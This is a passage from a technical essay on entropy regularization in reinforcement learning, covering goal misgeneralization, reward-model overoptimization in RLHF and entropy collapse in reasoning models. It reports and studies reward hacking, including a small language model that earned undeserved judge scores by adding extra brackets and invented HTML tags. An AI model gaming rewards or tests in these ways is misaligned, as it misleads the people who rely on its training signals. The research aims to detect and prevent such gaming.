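To test the approach, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three grid worlds. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies in the top-left corner. In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and the training levels usually contain few keys and many chests, so collecting every key is a good strategy. They varied the share of training levels that distinguished the true goal from the proxy from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as baselines.

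With levels drawn at random, agents learned the wrong goal unless around 10% of levels separated the two goals in the corner and key worlds, or 1% in the dish world. The regret-based methods generally needed fewer separating levels. In the corner world, all of them worked at 1%, and some worked at lower shares. The most capable adversary edited existing levels into similar ones and calculated the best possible return exactly. It prevented misgeneralization in all three worlds at every share above zero. When edits could move the cheese away from the corner, that kind of adversary could succeed even if none of the original levels separated the goals.

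A designer usually can't calculate the best possible return exactly, so the practical version uses the highest return that any earlier attempt achieved in the level. In the key world, this made the level-editing method worse than random levels. Agents rarely scored well in the separating levels by chance, so the method underestimated the best possible return there. An entropy term might help by making lucky successes more common, though nobody seems to have tested this.

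Regret-based training addresses the cause of the problem much more directly than an entropy term does, because the adversary changes which levels the agent sees, while random actions can only explore the levels the designer supplies. Regret-based training is the better remedy to try first if the designer can generate levels and trusts the reward in them.

### The experiment nobody has published

No published experiment appears to vary the entropy coefficient and measure goal misgeneralization. The closest is *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018), which introduced CoinRun and trained PPO agents on a fixed set of 500 levels with different entropy bonuses, then tested them on new levels. Raising the bonus above the usual 0.01 could improve test scores more than standard methods against overfitting, such as dropout or data augmentation. Replacing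 some of the agent's actions with random ones helped about as much.

But the coin was at the far right of every level, in training and in testing, so an agent that ignored the coin and ran to the wall would have scored as well as one that pursued the coin. The experiment therefore shows that an entropy bonus can help an agent get past unfamiliar obstacles, but it doesn't show which goal the agent learned.

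Work on the entropy of visited states has the same limitation. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) reports that policies trained to spread out over states explore new levels of three games, Maze, Jumper and Miner, almost as well as their training levels. This does not establish which goal an agent would learn from what it finds while exploring.

### How to run it

The missing experiment would take little compute in a grid world. The main difficulty is that an entropy term changes several things at once, including how fast the agent learns and how random its choices look in a test. A useful design has to separate these effects from a change of goal.

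**Training levels.** Three sets of levels would show whether entropy works by producing evidence or in some other way:

| Training levels | Expected effect if entropy works by producing evidence |
|---|---|
| Both goals always in the same place | None |
| Goals apart in 0.1%, 1% or 3% of levels | Helps if wandering agents find the true goal more often |
| Goals diverge only off the usual route, as in Key2Door | Helps if the agent is random enough to get there |

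A clear benefit in the first row would be the most surprising result. It would mean that entropy affects which goal is easier for the network to learn, a possibility that the objection at the start of this section does not rule out.

A reasonable range of entropy coefficients is 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, with rewards on the same scale in every run. The experimenter should test each nonzero coefficient both held constant and reduced to zero during training, since reducing it removes most of the protection against late mistakes. The experimenter should also record each agent's average entropy and how often it visits separating states. Advantage rescaling and batch size should stay fixed, because Suau found that both can affect generalization. Another group should have no entropy bonus but take a fixed share of its actions at random, to show whether the bonus has any effect that random actions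 alone do not.

Three to five runs per setting, which is common in this field, would be too few to tell whether entropy changes which goal is learned. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) followed up an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which agents trained to reach a yellow line then had to choose between an object of the same colour and one of the same shape. It trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze and evaluated them over more than 10 million episodes. The agents preferred colour because of the colour channel they happened to use to detect the object. Retraining with only a different random seed could change the preference, and about 1 agent in 500 solved the task in an unusual way.

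By a standard power calculation, an experiment needs about 93 agents per setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of misgeneralizing agents from 50% to 30%, at the usual 5% significance level. A hundred seeds per setting would be a sensible minimum, but would give only an 18% chance of seeing a type of agent that occurs once in 500 runs, so the experiment could not rule out rare failures.

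To separate the two goals, the test levels should contain both the intended goal and the proxy, well apart and at similar distances from the agent. The experimenter should record which one the agent reaches first and how often it reaches neither, over at least 100 episodes per agent. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger found that agents generally pursue a mixture of possible goals, so the experimenter should report a degree of preference rather than a pass or fail. Levels that contain only the intended goal would show whether the agent can reach it at all. A scripted player that heads for the proxy would show how often an agent reaches the intended goal by accident.

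Noise alone pushes every preference towards 50/50. In the worked example above, doubling τ moved the old goal's share from 78% to 65% without changing which goal the agent preferred. The experimenter should therefore test each agent twice, once sampling actions as in training and once always taking the most probable action. If the improvement appears only with sampled actions, entropy has probably made the agent less consistent without changing its goal. (An agent without randomness can get stuck in a loop, which is another reason to count the episodes in which it reaches neither object.)

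**Matching for training reward.** Agents with a large entropy bonus often learn more slowly. Cobbe and colleagues doubled the length of training for this reason, from 256 million to 512 million steps. At any given step, a high-entropy agent may look less committed to the proxy only because it has learned less overall. The experimenter should save each agent at regular intervals and compare agents both at the same number of training steps and at the same return on the training levels, measured without action noise. If a low-entropy agent whose training is stopped early does as well on the goal tests as a high-entropy agent, early stopping explains the apparent benefit of the entropy bonus.

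**Time of correction.** To test whether entropy regularization makes an agent easier to correct later, the experimenter can wait until 10%, 50% or 100% of the planned training is complete, then start mixing in levels that separate the goals. The experimenter then counts the further steps until the agent chooses the intended goal in, say, 90% of test episodes. When correction begins, half of the agents should keep their entropy coefficient and the other half should switch to a shared one. If the high-entropy agents still recover faster with the shared coefficient, their earlier training has made them easier to correct. If they don't, the benefit comes from exploring more during the correction, and a designer could get it by raising the coefficient only when needed. The experiment should also include a freshly initialized network trained on the corrected levels as a baseline, because starting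 again may be faster than correcting any of the agents.

Another group should keep the standard coefficient of 0.01 and train either on a larger share of separating levels or with a regret-based adversary. If moving the coin in a few more levels works as well as a tenfold increase in the entropy coefficient, it is the better choice, because it doesn't require the agent to act more randomly.

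## Training against a flawed reward model

People can't rate all of the millions of answers a language model writes during training, so developers often train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict people's ratings, and use its predictions as the reward. Because the reward model is a proxy, this kind of training is a practical test of whether an entropy term protects against reward hacking. In the most direct experiment so far, the entropy term did not protect against it, but a KL penalty towards a sensible reference policy did.

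### How overoptimization happens

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually begins with a model that developers have fine-tuned on good examples of the task. People compare pairs of its answers, and a reward model learns from their choices. Developers usually assume that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability 1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' rewards. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers with high predicted rewards, normally with a KL penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. In the simplest version, the prompt is the state and a complete answer is a single action.

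The reward model was trained mostly on answers from the fine-tuned model. As training changes the policy, the reward model scores answers that are less and less like those, and its errors grow. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) describes the typical result, from a controlled study by Gao and colleagues in which a stronger "gold" reward model stood in for people's real preferences. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold reward peaked and then fell, but the proxy reward kept rising, so a developer watching only the proxy would have seen steady progress. This pattern is called *overoptimization*.

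### An entropy term in place of the KL penalty

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested whether an entropy term could replace the KL penalty. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts from a standard dataset called TL;DR. With a KL penalty, the reward for an answer y to a prompt x was

r(x,y) − τ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

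and with an entropy term it was

r(x,y) − (τ/|y|) log π(y|x),

where |y| is the length of the answer in *tokens* (words or pieces of words). Dividing by the length means that the policy can't collect more entropy reward just by writing longer summaries.

The KL penalty had a weight of 0.05. For the entropy term, Çağatan and Akgün tried a weight of zero and six weights from 0.01 to 0.5. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then compared each trained model's summaries with reference summaries from the dataset. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o-mini chose the trained model's summary.

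| Model | Training | Learning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Fine-tuning only | – | Win rate of 30–35% |
| 1B | KL penalty | 10⁻⁶ | Win rate of about 50–55% when well tuned |
| 1B | Entropy term | 10⁻⁶ | Overoptimized at every weight |
| 1B | Entropy term | 10⁻⁷ | Comparable to no regularization |
| 1B | No regularization | 10⁻⁷ | Win rate of about 50% |
| 2.8B | KL penalty | 10⁻⁶ | Strong |
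| 2.8B | Entropy term | 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ | No run beat fine-tuning alone |

At the lower learning rate, the 1B model did about equally well with and without the entropy term, so its good results probably came from the small learning rate. The 2.8B model overoptimized severely in every entropy run, even when the learning rate was 20 times smaller than the one that worked with a KL penalty over the same number of updates.

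Çağatan and Akgün also tried limiting each update more strictly by reducing PPO's clipping range from 0.2 to as little as 0.0001, but the 2.8B model still overoptimized. Its final KL divergence from its reference model was about the same as that of the 1B model that had done well, so a KL divergence that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

The entropy reward fell and then stayed stable in the successful runs, but rose in the overoptimized ones. Çağatan and Akgün conclude that entropy makes reward hacking worse, but this evidence is only a correlation. Rising entropy could be a symptom of overoptimization, since an overoptimized model writes strange text, which tends to be less predictable. In either case, rising entropy during training is a warning sign.

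Reversing the sign of the entropy term, so that the policy earned reward for *low* entropy, came closer to a causal test. At the learning rate where every 1B entropy run had failed, weights of 0.05 and 0.1 gave stable training, and 0.05 was competitive with the KL penalty. But the reversed term did not work for the 2.8B model at any weight tried, so rewarding low entropy is not a reliable substitute for a KL penalty either.

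Each configuration used only one random seed, so small differences in results between entropy weights mean little. Chance is a less likely explanation for the failure of all the 2.8B entropy runs, although they presumably shared a reward model, which may have been unusually easy to exploit. The models are also very small by current standards. Still, the experiment gives developers no reason to expect that an entropy term can replace a KL penalty in RLHF.

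### Most possible outputs are nonsense

An entropy term pulls the policy towards all outputs equally, and for a language model almost all possible outputs are nonsense. The summaries in this experiment could be up to 53 tokens long. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁴⁹ strings of that length. If a sensible summary could continue in 100 different ways at every point, which is a generous estimate, there would be 10¹⁰⁶ sensible summaries, or one in every 10¹⁴³ strings.

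The optimal policy with an entropy term is the Boltzmann policy, which gives strings of the same length and reward the same probability. Suppose the reward model mistakenly scores one nonsense string in 10¹⁰⁰ as highly as the best summaries. These strings outnumber all the sensible summaries by 10⁴³ to 1, so the optimal policy almost always produces one of them. Lowering the temperature doesn't help, because the rewards are equal. A KL penalty makes each string's probability also proportional to its probability under the reference policy, which is tiny for nonsense.

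Real training runs don't get close to this optimum because they start from a fine-tuned model that almost never writes nonsense. The two terms also affect individual answers differently. Suppose the policy starts to write an odd 50-token answer that the reward model scores highly. Its average log-probability per token is −6 under the reference policy and −1.5 under the current one. With a weight of 0.05, the KL penalty subtracts 0.05 × 50 × 4.5, or about 11, from the reward. Çağatan and Akgün rescaled their rewards to a standard deviation of about 1, so a penalty of 11 would outweigh almost any error in the reward model's scores. The length-normalized entropy term adds 0.05 × 1.5, or 0.075, to the reward. For an ordinary summary with an average of −1 under both policies, the KL penalty is zero and the entropy term adds 0.05, so the odd answer gets a slightly larger entropy bonus.

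The same objective can work when the policy does not generate its own training data. By the Boltzmann formula, the difference in reward between two answers equals τ times the difference in their log-probabilities. Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) trains directly on a fixed set of preference pairs, raising the length-averaged log-probability of the preferred answer above that of the rejected one by a chosen margin. Çağatan and Akgün show that this is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning in closed form, with no separate reward model. SimPO performs well, and they suggest that the fixed data and the margin keep it stable. But their 1B model overoptimized at every margin with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and did much better at 2 × 10⁻⁷.

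A KL penalty is safer than an entropy term in this setting, but it can still fail. Çağatan and Akgün found that small changes in the penalty's weight could cause overoptimization, and that each model needed its own weight. Several groups have therefore looked for better penalties, each based on a different assumption about where the reward model goes wrong.

### Proxies that are reliable only in familiar situations

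In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) assume that the proxy and true rewards are correlated in the situations that some *base policy* visits. They define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do. A policy that optimized average speed made its self-driving cars block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely but the cars on the ramps never arrived.

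Let ρ be the correlation, and measure each policy's gain over the base policy in standard deviations of the reward under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²) ).

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which compares how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action:

χ² = Σ μ(s,a)² / μ_base(s,a) − 1,

where μ(s,a) is the (discounted) share of time that a policy spends taking action a in state s.

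Suppose ρ = 0.8 and the new policy spends half its time in situations that the base policy visits 1% of the time. The square root of the χ² divergence is then about 4.9, and the proxy reward has to rise by about 3 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any true gain. If the base policy visits those situations only 0.01% of the time, the required rise is about 30 standard deviations. The KL divergence grows much more slowly, from 1.6 to 3.9 nats, so a KL penalty does less to deter the new policy from moving into situations the base policy almost never visits.

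This bound also helps explain why the entropy term fails. With an entropy term, the base policy is in effect uniform, so ρ would be the correlation between proxy and true reward on random token strings. There is no particular reason to expect a reward model trained on comparisons of real summaries to be accurate on such strings, and the bound gives no guarantee when the correlation is near zero.

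Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty also differs from the usual KL penalty in RLHF because it applies to the situations a policy reaches rather than to the policy's choice of action in each situation. In a simulation of insulin treatment, the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions, but over time the patient's glucose left the healthy range.

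The table gives the median true reward over five seeds in four of their five environments. The penalty strengths are the ones that worked best.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
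| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

The χ² penalty made the biggest difference in the insulin task, where it performed nearly as well as training on the true reward, while the KL penalty did not improve on the base policy. In the chatbot task, a complete answer is one action, so penalizing actions is equivalent to penalizing situations. The advantage of χ² over KL there was 0.13, less than the standard deviation across the KL runs (0.27).

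This comparison used the true reward to choose the best regularization strength, which a developer who doesn't know the true reward can't do. The theorem suggests a strength, but the developer has to estimate ρ to use it. The approach also needs a base policy that already behaves reasonably, and it discourages good new strategies along with exploits.

### Rare answers with extreme rewards

A KL penalty can fail even with a good reference policy if the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few rare answers receive enormously inflated rewards. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, policies within any given KL limit can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues (2024) called this failure "catastrophic Goodhart", and *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues,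 2026) restates the result.

Suppose the reference policy produces a reward of about M with probability e^(−√M). A reward of 10,000 then has a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰. A new policy that writes such an answer once in a thousand times raises average reward by 10 and adds roughly 0.001 × (100 − 6.9), or 0.09 nats, of KL divergence from the reference policy. If it instead writes an answer with a reward of a million once in ten thousand times, it raises average reward by 100 and adds 0.10 nats. Average reward can grow without limit while the KL divergence hardly changes. If the probability fell as e^(−M²), as it roughly does for a bell curve, more extreme answers would add more KL divergence per unit of reward, and the KL penalty would eventually outweigh the added reward.

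In this example, at least 99.9% of the answers are unchanged. The proxy reward has risen enormously, but the average true quality is about the same, so training has been largely wasted. Training would do serious harm only if the few remaining answers were very bad.

Zhang and colleagues replace KL with the *Rényi divergence* of order α,

D_α = (1/(α − 1)) · log E[ (π/π_ref)^(α−1) ],

where the expectation is over the new policy's answers. As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence, and at α = 2 it is log(1 + χ²). The policy that writes an answer worth 10,000 once in a thousand times has a Rényi divergence of about 86 nats at α = 2, compared with 0.09 for KL. Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on D_α also limits how far the proxy reward can rise, for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards. This prevents unlimited inflation of the proxy, but doesn't guarantee that the true reward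 improves.

The experiments used a small reward model to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a stronger reward model as the gold standard. To create heavy tails, the absolute value of each proxy reward was raised to the power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign, which preserves the ranking of answers. The gold reward rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but typically rose and then levelled off for every α from 2 to 10.

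Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that common open reward models look approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so the main experiment shows what would happen under heavy tails, not that developers usually face them. In a second experiment, they trained a model to attack a reward model with meaningless strings of tokens. The KL-regularized run again had a heavier tail, and its gold reward rose and then fell, so optimization can also produce heavy-tailed errors. An entropy term would have the same weakness as a KL penalty, and its reference policy would be much worse.

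### Hedging against an uncertain reward

Another approach is to treat the reward model as uncertain and train a policy that does well across a range of plausible rewards. In the earlier robustness theorems, the entropy term limited how much the adversary could change the reward. These methods instead base the limit on the data or on an explicit estimate of the reward model's error.

In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2025) study training on a fixed set of preferences and trace reward hacking to answers that appear only rarely in the data. By chance, people may prefer a bad answer in its only comparison, and the policy then learns to write it. Training can also remove a good answer that the model was already using, if that answer lost its only comparison. They construct a problem with three possible answers and true rewards between 0 and 1, where several standard methods,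 including SimPO and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), lose more than 0.15 relative to the best available policy with a probability of at least about 10%. DPO's KL penalty does not prevent this failure.

Their method, POWER, trains the policy against an adversary that lowers the reward of the policy's answers but pays for disagreeing with the preference data. The adversary can therefore mark down answers with little data behind them more easily than answers with a lot. POWER also adds a *weighted entropy*,

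−Σ w(y) π(y) log π(y),

in which w(y) sets how much each answer's randomness counts. The objective reduces to an ordinary preference loss plus a term that imitates answers from a chosen baseline. For good answers that lost by chance, Rashidinejad and Tian gradually adjust the preference labels so that untrustworthy comparisons have less influence.

The full method scored up to 13.0 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 and up to 11.5 points higher on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks for chat models. These gains come from the whole combination, so they don't measure the entropy term's contribution. The policy also learns from a fixed dataset and imitates known answers, which makes it much harder for entropy to push it towards nonsense. POWER's results therefore don't contradict the failure that Çağatan and Akgün found when a policy trained on its own outputs.

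Wang and colleagues minimize regret relative to the best policy under the same plausible reward function. They let the true rewards of all answers to a prompt differ from the proxy by a total of at most δ. The best policy then spreads its probability over the answers near the top of the ranking. For the earlier example with three actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, their formula gives:

| δ | P(1.0) | P(0.9) | P(0.1) |
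|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

As δ grows, the policy approaches a uniform one. Unlike the Boltzmann policy, it gives a low-ranked answer no probability until δ is large enough that the answer could plausibly be the best. This justifies randomness better than a generic entropy bonus does, because the amount of randomness follows from a stated belief about the reward model's errors.

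In practice, Wang and colleagues add a bonus to the rewards of answers the policy samples, and increase δ as the policy moves away from its reference. Their method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.20 for PPO and 1.27 for GRPO, a common algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. A method that optimized the worst-case reward instead of the worst-case regret reached only 0.79, which suggests that a policy can be too pessimistic about its reward model.

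### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, don't keep the policy close to a reference at all. They assume that true quality changes gradually between similar answers. If the proxy reward changes sharply between two such answers, it must be wrong about at least one of them. A wrong answer with particular formatting might get a high score, for instance, while the same answer without it does not. They therefore steer training away from sharp peaks by maximizing

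J − γ ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the expected proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

They tested Qwen 2.5 models on general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset with a learned reward model, and on school mathematics problems with a language model as the judge. The judge had the correct answer and scored each attempt from 1 to 5.

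| Penalty | Instructions, 3B (win rate) | Mathematics, 0.5B (accuracy) | Mathematics, 1.5B (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the 0.5B model learned to get undeserved rewards from the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The gradient grew as the reward hacking began, so its size may also be a useful warning.

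Ackermann and colleagues also kept the KL penalty but periodically reset its reference to the current policy. On TL;DR, this raised the win rate of a 1B Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1%, as measured by a gold reward model. These figures aren't comparable with Çağatan and Akgün's win rates, which came from a different judge. Resetting the reference lets the policy move much further from its starting point, yet the proxy became more accurate late in each period between resets, as the gradient shrank. Weakening the KL penalty did not have the same effect. A reward model can therefore stay reliable without the policy staying close to the original model.

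The theory behind the gradient penalty covers policies with continuous actions and Gaussian noise, not language models. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that a proxy can be both flat and wrong, in which case their penalty could encourage reward hacking, though they did not observe this. The assumption of gradual change is debatable for mathematics, since a single wrong digit can make an answer worthless.

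The gradient penalty may also encourage early commitment. As in the earlier two-action example, the gradient shrinks as the policy becomes deterministic, whichever action it has chosen. A policy can therefore reduce the penalty by committing to one kind of answer, without the reward becoming any more accurate. We don't yet know whether this matters in large models, but a developer who uses the penalty should track the policy's entropy as well as its gradient.

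## Setting the strength and keeping entropy from collapsing

The effect of an entropy weight depends on the reward scale, the number of actions and the optimizer, so the same weight can leave one policy nearly deterministic and make another almost random. The designer therefore has to measure the policy's entropy before choosing a weight and during training. This matters most for language models trained on checkable answers. Their entropy often falls to almost nothing early in training, and a plain entropy bonus has worked poorly on them.

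### Measuring entropy before training

Measuring entropy before training gives the designer a baseline for later readings. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an average entropy of 0.37 nats per token on 1,000 training prompts before it was trained.

For a language model, this average is a crude summary, because the context almost completely determines most tokens. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Park, Kim and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics problems. The share of positions where the model gave one token a probability of at least 99% rose from 63% before training to 86% after 360 steps. Most of the entropy therefore comes from a minority of positions. According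 to *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), words that set the direction of an argument, such as "because" and "however", tend to have higher entropy.

For a designer worried about proxy goals, how much a model's strategies vary matters more than how much its wording does. One way to measure that variation is to sample 64 answers to the same prompt, sort them by strategy (such as solving the problem or tampering with the test), and calculate the entropy of the shares. If 60 answers use one strategy and 4 use the other, the entropy is 0.23 nats, regardless of how much the wording varies.

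### Choosing a weight or a target

A fixed weight is the simplest option. If the designer can guess how strongly the proxy favours the wrong action, the formula for keeping an action's probability above a floor gives a starting value. Otherwise, short runs with several weights can show which ones affect entropy at all.

The entropy weight is harder to choose when the algorithm rescales rewards. GRPO usually divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation σ of the rewards for that prompt, so a weight of τ has the same effect as a weight of τσ without the division. With a pass-or-fail reward, σ is 0.5 when the model solves half its attempts and 0.14 when it solves 98%. A fixed weight therefore acts like a temperature that falls as the model gets close to mastering a prompt.

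Most implementations of Soft Actor-Critic can adjust τ automatically. The designer sets a target entropy H₀, and the algorithm maximizes reward subject to the policy's average entropy being at least H₀. After each batch, it updates

τ ← τ − η · (H(π) − H₀).

If entropy is below the target, τ rises, and if entropy is above it, τ falls. (Many implementations update log τ instead, which keeps τ positive.)

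In the earlier example with actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, τ settles at 0.1 with a target of 0.58 nats and at 1 with a target of 1.04. If the designer multiplies all the rewards by ten, τ settles at a value ten times higher and the policy stays the same. The designer who sets a target therefore doesn't need to match τ to the reward scale.

But a target also keeps the policy random where the reward clearly favours one action. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 0 and 0. With an entropy target of 0.58 nats, τ rises to about 0.44 and the agent takes one of the worthless actions 17% of the time. At a fixed τ of 0.1, it would take one about once in 11,000 tries. A fixed weight makes more sense if the designer distrusts only small differences in the reward, and a target makes more sense if the designer distrusts large ones too.

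With continuous actions, a common default entropy target is −1 nat for each dimension of the action, such as each joint of a robot. For a Gaussian policy, this means a standard deviation of about 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. The default doesn't depend on how reliable the reward is, so a designer who wants protection against proxies should choose a target deliberately. If entropy is part of the return, a negative target can also lead the agent to end episodes early.

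Jin and colleagues used a similar rule for a language model. The rule raises the weight by a fixed step when entropy is below the target and lowers it otherwise, and it applies the entropy term only in the first case. Entropy still fell sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the target. To prevent early commitment, a designer should therefore start with a weight large enough to have an immediate effect.

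### Deciding when to lower it

At a fixed temperature, the policy stays partly random even if the reward is right. For a single decision, this reduces the reward by at most τH. The Boltzmann policy maximizes reward plus τH, so it scores at least as high on that sum as always taking the best action, which has zero entropy. In the three-action example at τ = 0.1, the limit is 0.058 and the actual loss is 0.03. Lowering τ to zero by the end of training removes this bias. Common schedules reduce τ linearly, halve it in stages, or set it to zero after a first phase.

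When to start lowering the entropy depends on its purpose. If it is only meant to help the agent find good actions, the designer can lower it once returns stop improving. If it is meant to make a mistaken reward easier to correct, the designer should keep it until they have finished checking the reward.

Before lowering τ, the designer should save a copy of the policy. If they later find a mistake in the reward, they can go back to the saved copy, correct the reward and lower τ again, which can be much faster than correcting the final policy.

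Another way to remove the bias is to keep the entropy term and have the deployed agent always take its most probable action. This gives up the robustness guarantee. The agent can also pick the wrong action if it was trained with future entropy as part of its return, because its ranking of actions then partly reflects how many choices each one leads to.

### Watching for failure

Average entropy can look normal in a run that is going wrong, so the designer should also track episode length, τ, the entropy of important choices, and a score that does not come from the training reward.

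| What the designer sees | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy climbs towards its maximum and reward stalls | The weight is too high | Lower the weight |
| Average entropy is steady, but the entropy of strategies falls | Trivial choices meet the target | Set the target on the choices that matter |
| Automatic τ keeps rising, but entropy stays near zero | A nearly deterministic policy responds very slowly | Return to an earlier copy with a higher starting τ |
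| Episodes get longer without more task reward | The agent collects entropy reward | Take entropy out of the return |
| Training reward rises and the independent score falls | The agent exploits the reward | Correct the reward |

### Entropy collapse in language models

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, for example by comparing it with a known result or running tests on code. This avoids the errors of a learned reward model, though the checker can have its own loopholes.

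In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 models from four families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, without an entropy term or KL penalty. Of the changes over 2,400 updates, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy occurred in the first 200 updates, rising to 94% and 93% by update 800. This rapid loss of randomness is called *entropy collapse*.

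In these runs, accuracy R on test problems closely followed the average entropy per token, H:

R = −a·exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data, but very little on which of three training algorithms is used. Accuracy stops improving at b − a, when entropy reaches zero. If a run starts with 1 nat of entropy, 94% of the total accuracy gain comes before entropy falls to 0.1 nats, according to the formula. For Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200, with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding.

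Cui and colleagues describe this as the model trading entropy for reward, but accuracy can improve without a large drop in entropy. When Jin and colleagues held entropy near its starting value, accuracy on AIME 2024 (a US mathematics competition) kept rising and overtook that of the run without an entropy term. In their experiments, the correlation between entropy and accuracy ranged from 0.63 on an instruction-following test to −0.89 on a coding benchmark. Cui and colleagues themselves found no relationship between the two when they intervened to control entropy. The formula therefore describes runs where entropy isn't controlled, and its ceiling doesn't necessarily apply to other runs.

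### Why entropy falls

For the natural policy gradient, the change in entropy in one update is approximately

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov( log π(a|s), A(s,a) ),

where η is the step size and the covariance is over the policy's own actions. Entropy falls when the likely actions are also the ones with high advantages.

Suppose a policy picks between two actions with probabilities of 90% and 10%. If only the common action earns a reward of 1, the covariance between an action's log-probability and its reward is about 0.2, and entropy falls. If only the rare action earns the reward, the covariance is about −0.2, and entropy rises. A capable model is usually right more often when it is confident, so training mostly reinforces what it already tends to write. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive during training.

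The formula also suggests that reinforcing a newly discovered exploit should raise the entropy of strategies while the exploit is rare, and lower it once the exploit accounts for more than half of the answers. If entropy rises and then falls as reward jumps, the designer should read some of the model's answers.

Jin and colleagues trace the collapse to tokens with positive advantages. Updating on such a token raises its probability and lowers that of the alternatives. The model mostly writes tokens that were already likely, so these updates concentrate probability further. Updating on a token with a negative advantage takes probability from that token and spreads it over the others.

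They tested this by training on only positive-advantage tokens in one run and only negative-advantage tokens in another. Entropy ended at 0.015 nats in the first run and 0.88 in the second. Despite this roughly sixtyfold difference, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was almost the same (42.3% and 42.7%), and both runs scored lower than ordinary training (45.0%). Entropy alone is therefore a poor guide to how well training is going.

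### How the clipping thresholds affect entropy

PPO and GRPO limit how far each token's probability can move in one round of updates. Let r be the token's new probability divided by its old one. A token with a positive advantage stops receiving updates when r exceeds 1 + ε_high, and a token with a negative advantage stops when r falls below 1 − ε_low. Both ε_high and ε_low are usually 0.2.

The upper limit lowers entropy because it restricts only the less likely tokens. A token with a probability of 1% stops at 1.2%, but a token at 90% cannot reach the limit, since even 100% is only 1.11 times 90%. Raising ε_high, a change known as Clip-Higher, lets rare but useful tokens gain probability faster. The lower limit raises entropy by stopping a penalized 1% token at 0.8%. Loosening it lets rare tokens fall further.

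Jin and colleagues found the same pattern in full training runs:

| ε_low | ε_high | Entropy (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.018 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.539 |
| 0.28 | 0.2 | 0.016 |
| 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.047 |

Park and colleagues isolated the effect of clipping on entropy by copying a model partway through training and giving each copy the same next update with different clipping. The upper limit reduced entropy by about 0.0015 nats, and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006 nats.

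Entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models trained on random rewards with both thresholds at 0.2, although the rewards contained no information about which answers were good. The optimizer alone can therefore make a model commit early. This effect depends on the model already having strong preferences between tokens, and it did not appear in a randomly initialized network.

### Comparing the remedies

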